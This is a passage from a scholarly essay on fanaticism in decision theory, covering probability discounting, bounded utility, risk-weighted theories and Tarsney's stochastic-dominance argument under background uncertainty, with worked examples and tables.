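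This justifies hesitation about particular long shots but does not count against the general thesis. If the number of lives were 100 times larger, the range would be 25 to 225, and the gift would be better at every point in it. The margin of error can justify hesitation however large the prize is only if it includes a probability of zero.

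## The view that fanaticism should be rejected

Several philosophers recommend treating any sufficiently small probability as zero when choosing, even when the chooser knows it is greater than zero, so that even a fanatic would have no reason to take a gamble that unlikely to succeed. Others keep the probabilities as they are but put an upper limit on utility, or change how a person combines probability with utility. Each proposal conflicts with some principle used to argue for fanaticism, so its defenders have to show that giving up the principle is more acceptable than letting someone die for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of something wonderful.

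### Why small probabilities might not count

Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that a rational person may ignore small enough probabilities because every practical activity has a tolerance. A carpenter who needs a plank one meter long can do the job properly without getting the length exactly right. Choosing is a practical activity too, so Smith concludes that the norms of rational choice cannot demand infinite precision about probabilities.

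But how much error a carpenter can tolerate depends on what the plank is for. A fanatic can reply that when 10¹⁵⁰ lives are at stake, a minute error in the probability makes an enormous difference to the expected value, so the decision calls for unusual precision. Smith's argument makes it plausible that rationality allows some tolerance, but it is less clear why the tolerance should apply to probabilities and not to expected value, where it would not stop a fanatic.

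Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, makes the stronger claim that people *ought* to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. His main reason is that we live only once. Someone who keeps accepting long shots will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door", and will have no other lives in which winnings could make up for it.

Pruss (2023) supports Monton with a finite version of the St. Petersburg game, which stops after a fixed number of flips and pays nothing if heads never comes up. Each possible flip adds one unit to the expected value, so a game limited to N flips is worth N units. Suppose a decade of torture is as bad as a million units are good. Someone who maximizes expected value should then accept the torture in return for a game limited to slightly over a million flips, although the chance of winning more than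 a million units is only about 1 in 500,000. A person who ignored chances below one in a million would count only the first 20 flips or so and value the game at about 20 units.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case in which a fanatic's losses almost certainly won't average out, even over many gambles. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a flip of a heavily biased coin. Heads brings bliss on an unimaginable scale, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of getting even one heads is one in a googolplex. Maximizing expected value still means accepting every time if the promised bliss is great enough.

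Monton's argument is most convincing when people gamble with their own lives. A donor who backs a failed research project can still live comfortably, and other donors may have better luck. But if the chance of success is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, success is unlikely even across all the donors who will ever live, so humanity also lives only once in the relevant sense. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post about Pascal's mugging, suggests a similar justification, that some probabilities are so small that they violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, but describes the resulting cutoff as still a bit arbitrary.

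Proposed thresholds vary widely. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768. By his figures, this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row.

### How to apply a threshold

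The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, considers outcomes one at a time. The agent drops every outcome less likely than the threshold, scales up the other probabilities so they add up to 1, and maximizes expected utility.

Ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold fails in an ordinary lottery. Suppose a machine holds ten million balls, numbered from 1 to 10,000,000, and the player wins the number of dollars on the ball drawn. Each outcome has a probability of 1 in 10 million. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores all of them and has nothing left from which to calculate the lottery's value, although the average prize is about $5 million. Grouping equally good outcomes does not help, because every prize is different. Grouping them into broad bands makes the answer depend on where someone draws the bands.

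Naive discounting also leaves an agent indifferent between a tiny chance of $1 million and no chance of anything. An obvious fix is to use the neglected outcomes to break ties, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting. But an agent who follows this rule can still prefer an inferior option. In this example from Kosonen, the columns are four possible states of the world and the threshold is 3%.

| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
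|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Under both options, $100 is too unlikely to count. Once the agent drops it, A offers a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B offers a 49/98 chance of $10, worth $5.00. The agent therefore chooses A, even though B pays at least as much in every column and ten times as much in one.

Ignoring unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes gives the right answer in this example but can make preferences circular. Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores states that are less than 2% likely. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

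- A beats B, because the 2% chance of $1,000 just meets the threshold and is worth $20.
- B beats C, because the 1% chance of $1,000 is below the threshold, which leaves $10 against $1.
- C beats A. They pay the same on a 1 but different amounts on a 2, so the agent treats these as separate states, each with a probability of 1%, and ignores both. That leaves $1 against nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better version, tail discounting. The agent ranks a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a slice at each end, each with a total probability equal to the threshold. The outcomes set aside count only to break ties. In the lottery with ten million balls, a threshold of one in a million removes the ten lowest and the ten highest prizes, and the average is still about $5 million. In the example with four states, A and B tie at about $5.11 and the tiebreaker favors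 B. Kosonen also considers stochastic discounting, in which the agent keeps the extreme outcomes but counts each as no better or worse than the most extreme outcome likely enough to matter.

### Long shots that tail discounting allows

Any threshold permits gambles just above it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, any sure good is still worse than a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of some finite prize, as long as utility has no ceiling. Taking such gambles seems hardly less objectionable than taking the ones the threshold excludes. A vague threshold might make the problem less glaring.

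Tail discounting can also count chances far below the threshold. The agent removes a slice of the whole distribution, and Kosonen observes that a mugger's offer can fall outside that slice. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and there is already a 1-in-1,000 chance that 10²⁰ happy lives will exist, and otherwise none will. A mugger offers a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10¹⁸ lives if the 10²⁰ do not exist. On its own, the offer would be in the top slice and the agent would ignore it. But the 10²⁰ lives already fill the top slice, so the agent counts the mugger's offer in full, as a billion lives in expectation.

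The agent could instead measure each outcome as a change from what would have happened anyway. This puts the mugger's offer back in the top slice. But Kosonen notes that a version of stochastic discounting that works this way must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, because it ignores uncertainty about the background.

Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise form of discounting either recommends gambles much like the ones it was supposed to rule out or leads to circular preferences. In Cibinel's view, letting the threshold vary with the context, as Smith suggests, does not help, because one of the two problems returns.

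A defender could give up precision and treat discounting as rough advice for people. Monton admits that he does not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory." Rough advice may be enough for a person who meets a mugger, but the forum writers wanted a rule that a machine could follow exactly.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose someone can get a trivial benefit by accepting a 1-in-2-million risk of death, and ignores risks below one in a million. They will accept. If the same offer comes every four minutes or so throughout an eighty-year life, that makes about ten million offers. The chance that accepting all of them would prove fatal is

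1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 99.3%.

None of the person's choices seems dangerous by their own standards. Isaacs raised this kind of objection to Smith in 2016, arguing that ignoring small probabilities would permit arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little gain.

Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The risk from the whole series is far above the threshold, so the person should refuse the series. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to seatbelts. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had used seatbelts and helmets to show that one-in-a-million chances can matter. The post agrees that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, because it reduces a driver's overall risk of death, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million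 chance of a very large payoff.

This is a sensible answer for seatbelts, but it requires an account of which choices belong together, and that is harder to give when different people make the choices. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defense systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators can avoid this by asking what they could achieve as a group. But then whether an operator should fire depends on how many other systems exist, however far away they are. Opponents of fanaticism had already faced the complaint that their choices depend on distant facts, such as the happiness of the ancient Egyptians.

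People who discount small probabilities but add up risks across people have to reject the principle that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for each individual. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If each person can rationally ignore the risk, the shot is a better prospect for everyone, yet it is plainly wrong to fire. The example gives discounters a reason to reject this principle, which is behind some of the arguments for fanaticism, including the argument about two islands and one boat. But they then need another explanation of how the interests of individuals determine what is best.

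A threshold also makes people insensitive to differences below it. Barrington (2022) lists several such objections in *Deontological decision theory*. Someone who ignores an unlikely state will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. They will also refuse any bet on that state, however generous the odds. Using neglected outcomes as tiebreakers avoids strict indifference, but the person still won't pay a cent to cut the risk of disaster from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion.

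### Kosonen's money pump

Kosonen's main objection to tail discounting does not need a long series of choices. It uses a money pump, a set of trades that leads someone to pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the agent owns a ticket that pays $1 with a probability of 98%. The rest of the time, it turns into an even gamble between winning $1 and losing $1 million. The steps are as follows:

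1. The overall chance of losing $1 million is 1%, so the loss falls entirely in the bottom slice. The agent values the ticket at a full $1.
2. A trader promises that if the ticket turns into the gamble, the agent can cancel it and walk away with nothing. The agent knows it would accept, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is much too large to ignore.
3. With this promise, the ticket amounts to a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. Removing 1% from each end leaves some of the chance of nothing in the middle, so the agent values the ticket at about $0.99.
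4. The agent therefore pays the trader half a cent to withdraw the promise. It could have kept the original ticket for free by turning down both of the trader's offers.

So the agent has paid to lose the chance to escape a terrible gamble. This happens because the agent's preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, all else being equal. Mixing a dangerous gamble with a safe payment can push the probability of the danger below the threshold, so the agent can prefer the mixture that contains the worse gamble.

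The agent could avoid paying by adopting a plan at the start and sticking to it. Kosonen replies that the plan would require refusing to cancel a gamble with equal chances of winning $1 and losing $1 million, and the example works just as well with a larger loss. Evaluating similar choices together does not help either, since there is only one gamble. Fanatics are also vulnerable to money pumps when gambles have infinitely many outcomes. But the case against tail discounting needs only a few outcomes, and the agent's preference would be alarming even if nobody exploited it.

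### Discounting by knowledge

Another version ties the cutoff to what a person knows. According to Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), agents should first rule out what they know to be false and then maximize expected utility. Pascal knows that the mugger will not deliver a thousand quadrillion happy days, so he should ignore the promise. Perhaps the player in the St. Petersburg game also knows that the coin will not land tails a thousand times in a row.

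Knowledge matters for reasons unconnected with fanaticism, so this approach's cutoff is less arbitrary than a number such as one in a million. The approach also explains why the mugger seems different from a lottery with published odds. But many philosophers deny that anyone can know that a lottery ticket will lose merely because its odds are poor. If they are right, the approach does not rule out a fanatical gamble whose odds are public. If they are wrong, knowledge presumably requires some minimum probability, and proponents must still decide where to put the threshold.

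Kosonen also constructs a money pump against this view. Ticket A pays a great prize for guessing seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose the agent knows that A will lose but does not know that B will. It owns B, and if it gets five numbers right, a trader will offer to exchange B for A. At that point the agent will no longer know that A is going to lose, and will gladly make the exchange. But for now it considers A worthless, so it pays the trader not to make the offer.

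One way to avoid this problem is to accept that people who know something also know that they know it. The agent then cannot be sure that A will lose while thinking that it might stop knowing this when it learns more. Either the agent does not know that A will lose, or it also knows that B will. However, many epistemologists reject this principle.

### Bounded utility

A ceiling on utility avoids all the questions about how to divide up outcomes, and it lets an agent keep the independence axiom. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is

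u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰).

Utility has a ceiling of 1, and saving 10 billion lives has a utility of exactly 0.5. An even chance of saving any larger number has an expected utility below 0.5, so saving 10 billion lives for certain is better than a probability of one half or less of saving any larger number.

In general, a gamble that pays off with probability p has an expected utility below p. If p is no greater than the utility of the sure option, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better. The table gives the probability that a gamble has to exceed before any prize can make it better than the sure option.

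| Lives saved for certain | Probability the gamble must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | about 1% |
| 10 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | about 99% |

The agent will take very long odds when one life is at stake but is extremely cautious when a trillion are. A fixed probability threshold cannot produce this pattern, because the threshold stays the same whatever the sure option is.

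One defense of a ceiling on utility comes from the axioms of expected utility theory. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms require bounded utility, which makes it the orthodox position in decision theory. The continuity axiom shows why. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the axiom requires that a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, be worse than Y. Without a ceiling, there can be a St. Petersburg gamble that is better than every finite prize. Even a minute chance of playing it is better than any sure finite prize, which violates the axiom. This is a strong reason for people who already accept continuity, but a fanatic can reply that the axiom excludes something very like fanaticism from the start.

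A second defense is that value itself levels off. Beckstead and Thomas mention, skeptically, the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that additional years of happy life have limited value for a person. It is even harder to believe that saving a stranger's life matters less because someone has already saved billions of others, so a bound is easier to defend as caution about risk than as a claim about value.

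The caution has to be extreme to prevent fanaticism, and it also affects choices between gambles with ordinary probabilities. Kosonen adapts a coin-toss example from Beckstead and Thomas to lives and headaches. Under option A, heads creates 10³⁰ happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. Under option B, heads creates vastly more lives and tails gives two people headaches. Suppose that a headache is as bad as a hundred-millionth of a life is good, and that the curve has about the same slope just below zero as just above it. The second headache then reduces utility by 10⁻¹⁸ units, while all the additional lives add less than 10⁻²⁰. The agent therefore chooses A to avoid a 50% chance of one more headache.

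Kosonen also proves that combining bounded utility with the view that the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being leads to choices that are better for nobody and worse for some. In the island case, for example, a rescuer can either save the 10 billion people on a small island for certain or take a 40% chance of saving the 100 billion on a large one, and nobody knows who is where. Saving the small island has a utility of 0.5. Trying for the large one has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.909, or about 0.36, so the rescuer chooses the small island. But each person's chance of rescue is about 9% if the boat goes to the small island and 36% if it goes to the large one, so this choice makes everyone four times less likely to survive.

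A ceiling on goodness also doesn't prevent fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous suffering. That requires a floor, which is harder to defend. Suppose the utility of n lives of torment is −n/(n + 10¹⁰). Then the certainty of 10 billion such lives has a utility of −0.5, while a 50% chance of any greater number, even a googolplex, has an expected utility above −0.5. The agent therefore takes the gamble, which is reckless in the ordinary sense, despite being very cautious about good outcomes.

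It is not absurd to say that a world with 10³⁰ happy lives is so good that the next improvement is hardly worth a risk. But Beckstead and Thomas think an additional year of suffering seems no less bad when there has already been a great deal of suffering. People who share that judgment could keep the limit on how good an outcome can be and drop the limit on how bad it can be. They would then be fanatical about avoiding suffering, and a mugger who made threats instead of promises could still exploit them.

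### Risk-weighted theories

Caution about long shots might have nothing to do with utility. Buchak's risk-weighted theory captures it with a separate function, r, that applies to probabilities. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, the value of a prospect is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …,

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, P₃ is the probability of getting at least x₃, and so on. The person starts with what they are sure to get, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. Suppose a prospect offers an even chance of saving 10 lives or 30, utility equals the number of lives, and r(p) = p². The value is 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15, compared with an expected value of 20.

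The best case for Buchak's theory is that it separates two reasons for turning down a gamble. One person might refuse because the additional 20 lives matter less to them than the first 10. Another might value all the lives equally but care especially about how badly things could go. Expected utility theory has to represent both attitudes with the same curve.

However, squaring the probability only raises the payoff a long shot needs. A one-in-a-million chance has to offer more than 10¹² lives, instead of more than 10⁶, to beat saving one life for certain. Beckstead and Thomas explain why no weighting of this kind prevents fanaticism. The gamble's value is r(p)u(V), and if r(p) is positive and utility has no upper limit, a large enough V can make this value exceed any given amount.

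Buchak's formal theory requires r to increase throughout, so r(p) is positive for every positive probability p. Letting r be zero up to some threshold would prevent fanaticism, but only by discounting small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme case of risk weighting, in which r is infinitesimally close to 0 at the bottom of the range, infinitesimally close to 1 at the top and a straight line in between. A supporter of Buchak who wants to reject fanaticism therefore needs either a threshold or a bound on utility. Since r already accounts for caution, the bound would have to be justified as a claim about value itself, which is less plausible than justifying it by caution.

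Bottomley and Williamson, who defended the opponents of fanaticism against Wilkinson, favor a different approach, weighted-linear utility theory. It gives each *outcome* a positive weight, w, and the value of a prospect is a weighted average:

[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + p₂w(x₂)u(x₂) + …] / [p₁w(x₁) + p₂w(x₂) + …].

A cautious person gives less weight to better outcomes. One advantage of this weighted average over Buchak's theory is that randomizing between two equally good options never makes things worse. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², saving 25 lives for certain and having an even chance of saving 100 are both worth 25. Flipping a coin to decide between them is worth only 18.75, which is hard to explain if the person does not mind which of the two they get. A weighted average gives 25 in all three cases.

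For a prize V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, the formula becomes

εw(V)u(V) / [εw(V) + (1 − ε)w(0)].

Whether this prevents fanaticism depends on how quickly the weights fall. Let utility equal the number of lives:

- **If w(x) = 1/(1 + x),** then w(V)u(V) is always below 1, and a one-in-a-million gamble is never worth more than about a millionth of a life, however large V is. Saving V lives for certain is still worth V, with no ceiling.
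- **If w(x) = 1/√(1 + x),** then w(V)u(V) grows without limit. A one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than 10¹² lives beats one sure life, just as it does when Buchak's agent squares the probability.

So the theory can reject fanaticism without bounding utility, but only if utility multiplied by weight is bounded. This may be closer to bounded utility than it seems. With the weights 1/(1 + x), the value of a prospect is 1/E − 1, where E is the expected value of 1/(1 + x). That ranks prospects exactly as expected utility theory does with the bounded function x/(x + 1). Other weights produce rankings that no utility function can reproduce, but they too must shrink almost as fast as the stakes grow. A defender of the theory still has to explain why a rational person should give so little weight to very good outcomes, and the explanation will probably resemble one of the defenses of bounded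 utility.

### Where the proposals disagree

The theories that succeed in rejecting fanaticism are all timid, whether they limit probabilities, utilities or weights, so they all face the objections about distant galaxies and ancient Egypt. The choice of theory still matters a great deal in practice. The table compares tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, the bounded function n/(n + 10¹⁰), and Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² and no bound. It assumes that the agent is certain about the rest of the world.

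| Sure option | Gamble | Tail discounting | Bounded utility | Squared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 1% chance of 1,000 lives | Gamble | Gamble | Sure life |
| 1 life | 10⁻⁸ chance of 10³⁰ lives | Sure life | Gamble | Gamble |
| 10¹⁰ lives | 50% chance of 10³⁰ lives | Gamble | Sure lives | Gamble |
| 1 life | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10²⁵⁰ lives | Sure life | Sure life | Gamble |

Squaring the probability makes the agent more cautious than the others in the first case, which few people find troubling, and leaves it fanatical in the last. Tail discounting and bounded utility give the same answer in the last case but different answers in the middle two. In those two, someone who objects to absurdly low odds will probably prefer tail discounting, while someone who mainly wants to avoid gambling away something already very good will prefer bounded utility.

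Changing the threshold or the ceiling would change some of these answers, and the arguments for the theories don't determine either number. Monton accepts this for thresholds and thinks each person can set their own, within reason. Kosonen finds that reasonable for an individual's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better. Two donors with different thresholds would give different answers about the same two charities.

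## The view that rationality permits either attitude

Two donors who disagree about a long shot may both be rational. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), first circulated in 2018, Tarsney proposed that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. The economist Charles Manski had defended a similar rule in 2011, for different reasons. Tarsney found that the rule becomes much stronger when people take account of background uncertainty, their uncertainty about value in the world that the present choice cannot affect. Without background uncertainty, the rule seems far too weak. It lets someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least 10.

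### Methuselah's box

In Tarsney's example, Methuselah is the only being who will ever live, and he has one choice to make, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years, but neither option dominates the other, and Tarsney thinks Methuselah may choose either.

Now suppose a box will add a random number of years to whatever Methuselah gets. The number can be negative, and a negative total means years of unhappy life. The random number comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from the peak. This one is centered at zero with a scale of 10,000, so its density falls by about 63% with every 10,000 years away from zero. The table gives Methuselah's chances of reaching various totals.

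| Total of at least | Taking the sure 100 years | Taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20,000 years | 93.30% | 93.33% |
| 100 years | 50.00% | 50.21% |
| 20,000 years | 6.83% | 6.88% |

The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates. As in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt, the comparison depends on how large a shortfall each option can make up. The sure option can make up 100 years, and a winning gamble can make up 1,500. The box is almost equally likely to land anywhere in the gamble's range, which is 15 times as wide, so even a 10% chance of winning helps about 1.5 times as much as the sure option.

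Without the box, playing safe guaranteed Methuselah at least 100 years, so he had a good reason to do it. The box removes that guarantee, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least 100 years.

Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world is in much the same position. Estimates of the number of mammals and other vertebrates alive today vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether the lives of past animals were good on balance. He concludes that the middle half of a reasonable person's probability distribution for total value must span at least the value of about a billion human lives.

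### The test for dominance

Suppose an agent can secure a value v for certain or take a chance p of a larger value V. Let F(x) be the probability that the background value is x or less. If the agent takes the sure option, the total is t or less with probability F(t − v). If it gambles, the probability is (1 − p)F(t) + pF(t − V). The gamble therefore dominates if

(1 − p)F(t) + pF(t − V) ≤ F(t − v) for every t,

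and the left side is strictly smaller for some t.

For a Laplace background with scale b, the condition is hardest to meet at low totals, where F(t) shrinks by a factor of exp(−v/b) when t falls by v. (Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x.) Dividing both sides by F(t) and rearranging gives

p ≥ [1 − exp(−v/b)] / [1 − exp(−V/b)].

When V is small compared with b, the right side is close to v/V, the chance at which the two options have equal expected value. When V is much larger than b, the right side is close to v/b, and increasing the prize further barely changes it. The table shows this change for one sure life and a background scale of a billion lives.

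| Prize | Chance that makes expected values equal | Chance that makes the gamble dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million lives | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 95 million |
| 1 billion lives | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 632 million |
| 10 billion lives | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 10¹⁰⁰ lives | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | about 1 in 1 billion |

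Between the two columns, the gamble has the higher expected value, but dominance does not require anyone to take it. Dyson's Wager, with its 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance, is optional no matter how many lives it could save. Paying a mugger five dollars is also optional if the mugger's story has a probability well below one in a billion and the money could otherwise do as much good as saving a life.

The threshold also rises with the size of the sure option. It is about one in a million for 1,000 sure lives and about 9.5% for 100 million. If b is 1,000, an agent is required to give up only about 10 units, even for a 1% chance of infinite value.

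Above the threshold, even people who reject fanaticism are required to take the gamble. This includes agents with bounded utility functions, because any utility function that increases with value respects dominance.

### Why the tails matter

Even with a wide background, the gamble may fail to dominate saving one life for certain. Suppose the background value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 billion to 1 billion lives. Saving one life for certain then guarantees a total of at least −1 billion plus one. The gamble could leave the total below that, so it cannot dominate.

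A normal distribution has no lower limit, but its tails are too thin. Its density falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the center, so F(t − v) eventually becomes tiny compared with F(t). There is therefore some very low total that the sure option is more likely to exceed, whatever the prize.

Dominance can fail at extremely unlikely totals. If the standard deviation is a billion lives, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people beats saving one life for sure at every level down to about 10 million standard deviations below the average. The probability of a total that low is a decimal point followed by more than 20 trillion zeros. Dominance has to hold at every level, so even this failure is enough to make either choice permissible.

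Tarsney gives several reasons to think that people's actual uncertainty has fatter tails. With thin tails, a person would have to be vastly more confident in one enormous total than in another that differs from it by a single life, although no evidence distinguishes them. He also considers a prior from cosmology for the size of a finite universe, whose probability density falls as the volume to the power −5/3, much more slowly than the Laplace distribution's.

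His simplest argument is that a mixture of distributions inherits the fattest tail among them. Suppose someone is almost sure that the background is normal with a standard deviation of a billion lives, but has a one-in-a-million credence that it is a Laplace distribution with a scale of a billion. Then a chance of about 5 in a billion of a large enough prize dominates saving one life for certain.

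This is a strong reply to the objection that the result needs special assumptions. But a practical requirement still rests on beliefs about totals that are almost certainly wrong, and people who are comfortable ignoring tiny probabilities may wonder why they should care which option does better in those cases.

### The two general results

Tarsney proves two theorems that extend these examples to other choices. Under the first, an option with a higher expected value than another dominates it if there is enough independent background uncertainty with fat enough tails.

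A comparison between one sure life and a 1% chance of 1,000 shows how the proof works:

1. The sure option is 99 percentage points more likely to save at least one life. This gives the gamble a downside of 0.99 lives.
2. The gamble is one percentage point more likely to save each of the other 999. This gives it an upside of 9.99 lives, about ten times the downside.
3. The gamble therefore dominates if the background density never changes by as much as a factor of ten over any stretch of 1,000 lives.
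4. Stretching a fat-tailed distribution makes its density change more slowly, so enough stretching always meets this condition.

A Laplace background meets the theorem's condition when its scale is above about 433 lives. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the exact test requires a scale of only about 100.

According to the second theorem, for any given background, an option does not dominate if its advantage depends on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs, however large those payoffs are. Tarsney illustrates both results with a modest Laplace background that has 95% of its probability between −500 and 500 lives. The alternative to doing nothing has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. It has the higher expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates at about 25.2%. If it could save 2,000 people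 instead of two, the thresholds would be 0.025% and 0.3%, so dominance would require about twelve times the probability needed for higher expected value.

Luciano Pomatto and his co-authors independently discovered that background uncertainty can create dominance, and published their work in 2020. They also showed that no background can make an option dominate one with a higher expected value, and that adding an independent background never removes existing dominance. Tarsney returns to the subject in *Expected Value, to a Point*, which his University of Toronto page lists as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

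### Constrained Permissivism

By 2026, Tarsney no longer treated dominance as the whole of rational choice. His book of that year defends Constrained Permissivism, which allows some attitudes and forbids others:

- **Permitted:** refusing some long shots in favor of a sure thing, however large the prize. This includes maximizing the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value.
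- **Permitted:** having incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.
- **Forbidden:** being fanatical without limit.
- **Forbidden:** always preferring some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability toward a better outcome, whatever the prize and whatever its probability was beforehand.

The last attitude is a more general form of anti-fanaticism, and even bounded utility does not satisfy it. Suppose the utility of x lives is x/(x + 10¹⁰), and that 10³⁰ happy lives will exist unless a one-in-a-trillion disaster leaves none. An agent with this function would rather remove the risk than add a billion lives for certain, because the extra lives would add almost nothing to a utility already so close to its upper limit. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, had already argued that the general view conflicts with very weak principles, including that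 preferences should not run in a circle. His case against unlimited fanaticism depends on gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Permissivism therefore limits which preferences are rational, but the limits are loose. An agent can value lives in direct proportion to their number up to some unimaginably large total and only then let its utility level off. It can also follow expected value in one choice after another without deciding in advance where it will stop. Its ranking of any finite set of options can match the expected value ranking exactly. The general anti-fanatic has less freedom, because some finite sets of options are enough to make its preferences circular.

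Incomplete preferences seem to lead to mistakes. Suppose a donor has no preference between saving 10 lives for certain and some long shot, and none between the long shot and saving nine lives for certain. The donor might swap the 10 lives for the long shot, then swap the long shot for the nine. Tarsney answers this by applying dominance to plans as well as single acts. A donor who gives up the 10 lives must intend not to accept nine later, since keeping the 10 would have been better.

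This works as long as the donor remembers the plan and keeps to it. It also gives past choices some authority over present ones, which critics of incomplete preferences may resist. According to the University of Toronto, Tarsney has co-written a forthcoming article, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Its title suggests that he sees dominance as a threat to incomplete preferences too.

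### Whether the background is independent

The results require the background to be independent of both the choice and its outcome, which is a stronger condition than the choice being unable to affect the background. For example, positronium research can succeed only if the universe has the right structure, and the same structure might allow distant civilizations to flourish. The donor cannot affect those civilizations, but the research is more likely to succeed in worlds that contain them.

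Suppose the research can succeed only if the background value is above its median. In the worse half of cases the research never helps, while the bednets always save a life. The bednets therefore give a better chance of reaching any total below the median, and the research cannot dominate, however large the prize. Correlation in the other direction makes dominance easier. If a long shot with a very large prize can succeed only when the background value is below the median, it needs only about half the usual overall chance of success to dominate.

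A defender can count the correlated uncertainty as part of the options and use only the rest as background, such as uncertainty about the value of past life on Earth, which probably has little to do with whether positronium computers are possible. But this makes the outcomes of the options much more spread out, so the remaining background has to be wider to have the same effect. The objection does not defeat the theorems, but it means that large total uncertainty is not enough to show that a particular gamble is dominant.

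### Choices that dominance leaves open

Forum readers used Tarsney's work to reconcile expected value with the common preference for sure things. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* explains how uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make a gamble better "across the board". Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, saw some value in dominance as a backup when expected values fail, but called it absurd to replace expected value with dominance altogether.

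Dominance works well as a backup to expected value. If the background follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are fatter than the Laplace distribution's, the total value of the world has no defined expected value under any option, but one option can still dominate another.

As a complete theory, dominance is harder to defend. Suppose a donor faces two separate long shots with the same prize and the same chance of success, one in two billion. The donor gives up 10 sure lives to take the first, but refuses to give up one sure life to take the second. With a background scale of a billion lives and a vast enough prize, dominance permits each choice on its own. Together they are plainly worse than refusing the first and taking the second, which would have given the same chance of the prize and saved nine more people. The rule in *Exceeding Expectations* assesses one choice at a time, so it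 permits both choices, while the book's requirement on plans rules out the combination if the donor knows that both choices are coming.

Even with that addition, the theory permits either taking or refusing a single long shot below the threshold. Tarsney counts this as an advantage because he considers such gambles optional rather than irrational. Someone who wants to know which option is *better* will be less satisfied, since the theory allows two people with the same evidence and values to choose differently.

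The opposite complaint is that dominance requires too much. If the background scale is a billion lives, a donor must let one person die for a 2-in-a-billion chance of saving enough others. Tarsney accepts this as a discovery about what people should do, because he thinks the case for dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about particular gambles. His position is therefore a compromise in theory, but in practice it gives the same answer as expected value at odds that many people would find ridiculous.

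### Whose value counts

Tarsney's calculations assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value the agent adds and the background value that exists anyway. They also assume that everyone counts impartially, including strangers and animals, which determines the size of the background value. Neither assumption is essential to dominance itself, but changing them can change the results a great deal.

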